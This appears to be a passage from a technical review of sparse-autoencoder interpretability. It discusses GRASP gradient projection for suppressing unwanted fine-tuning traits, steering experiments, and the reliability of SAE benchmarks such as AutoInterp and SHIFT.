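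GRASP did best without using interpretable units at all. It first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the strongest direction in each weight update, described by an output vector $u$ and an input vector $v$. It then discards the tuned model and trains again, removing that direction from every gradient $g$:

$$g\leftarrow g-\langle g,\,uv^{\top}\rangle\,uv^{\top}$$

The model keeps whatever it already represented along this direction but can't add to it. In a second test on a small model trained on bad medical advice, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared GRASP with removing the same output directions from the activations. Misaligned answers fell from 2.7% to 0.5% with GRASP and to 1.3% with the alternative, so the effect can depend on where the intervention acts as well as which direction it targets.

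GRASP assumes that the unwanted trait is the strongest and most consistent thing the model learns from the new data, which was apparently true in these tests. If the task itself produced the strongest direction, the method would suppress part of the task, and someone would have to interpret the direction to notice. Interpretable units are most useful when only a person's judgement can tell an unwanted concept from a wanted one, as with the professors and nurses.

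Interpretable representations can also reveal weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. Gao and colleagues found that one of their sparse models averaged a signal for opening brackets over the whole text to measure how deeply a Python list was nested. They predicted that a longer list would dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly, and it did. Longer lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

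### Do more interpretable SAEs work better?

If interpretability makes units more useful, SAEs with higher interpretability scores should be better tools. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* with 90 SAEs of five designs on three language models. They measured interpretability with AutoInterp, a common test of language models' descriptions of latents. They measured usefulness by adding a latent's direction to the model's activations and having another model judge whether the output expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

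The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs. Among the least sparse, it was close to zero or negative, though this could be due to chance.

A weak link isn't surprising, because the two scores depend on different parts of an SAE. AutoInterp depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, while steering uses only the latent's decoder direction. A latent could detect cakes perfectly even if steering with its direction did little to make the model write about them.

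Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. Steering scores rose by about half compared with the best earlier selection method, but the correlation with interpretability disappeared. They conclude that interpretability is irrelevant or even harmful for the most effective latents. However, according to the paper's overview, this second comparison was between interpretability and the *gain* from selection. SAEs that already steered well had less room to improve, which could hide a positive link between interpretability and steering.

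The interpretability score may be part of the problem. Mencattini and colleagues checked whether common scores behave as their theory predicts. If one SAE has fewer active latents and a lower error than another, they expect it to be more polysemantic. AutoInterp scored it as less polysemantic in 89% of such pairs, where a random score would do so in 50%. But the theorem only concerns the most monosemantic SAE possible within given limits on active latents and error. A poorly trained SAE can be worse on all three measures, so the 89% result is weak evidence against AutoInterp.

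*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the same collection of scores more directly. One is an automated version of SHIFT that measures how well removing latents corrects a biased probe. With 500 latents removed, the score fell as the SAEs trained. On artificial data with known concepts, worse SAEs scored better when many latents were removed. These results make the automated score a poor way to compare SAEs, but they don't undermine the original SHIFT result, which relied on people to choose the latents.

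When Chanin compared four similar SAE designs, only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the designs, and AutoInterp wasn't one of the seven. The most reliable score came from sparse probes on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. Wang and colleagues' SAEs differed more from each other, but measurement noise usually weakens a correlation, so the true correlation between interpretability and steering could be higher than 0.30.
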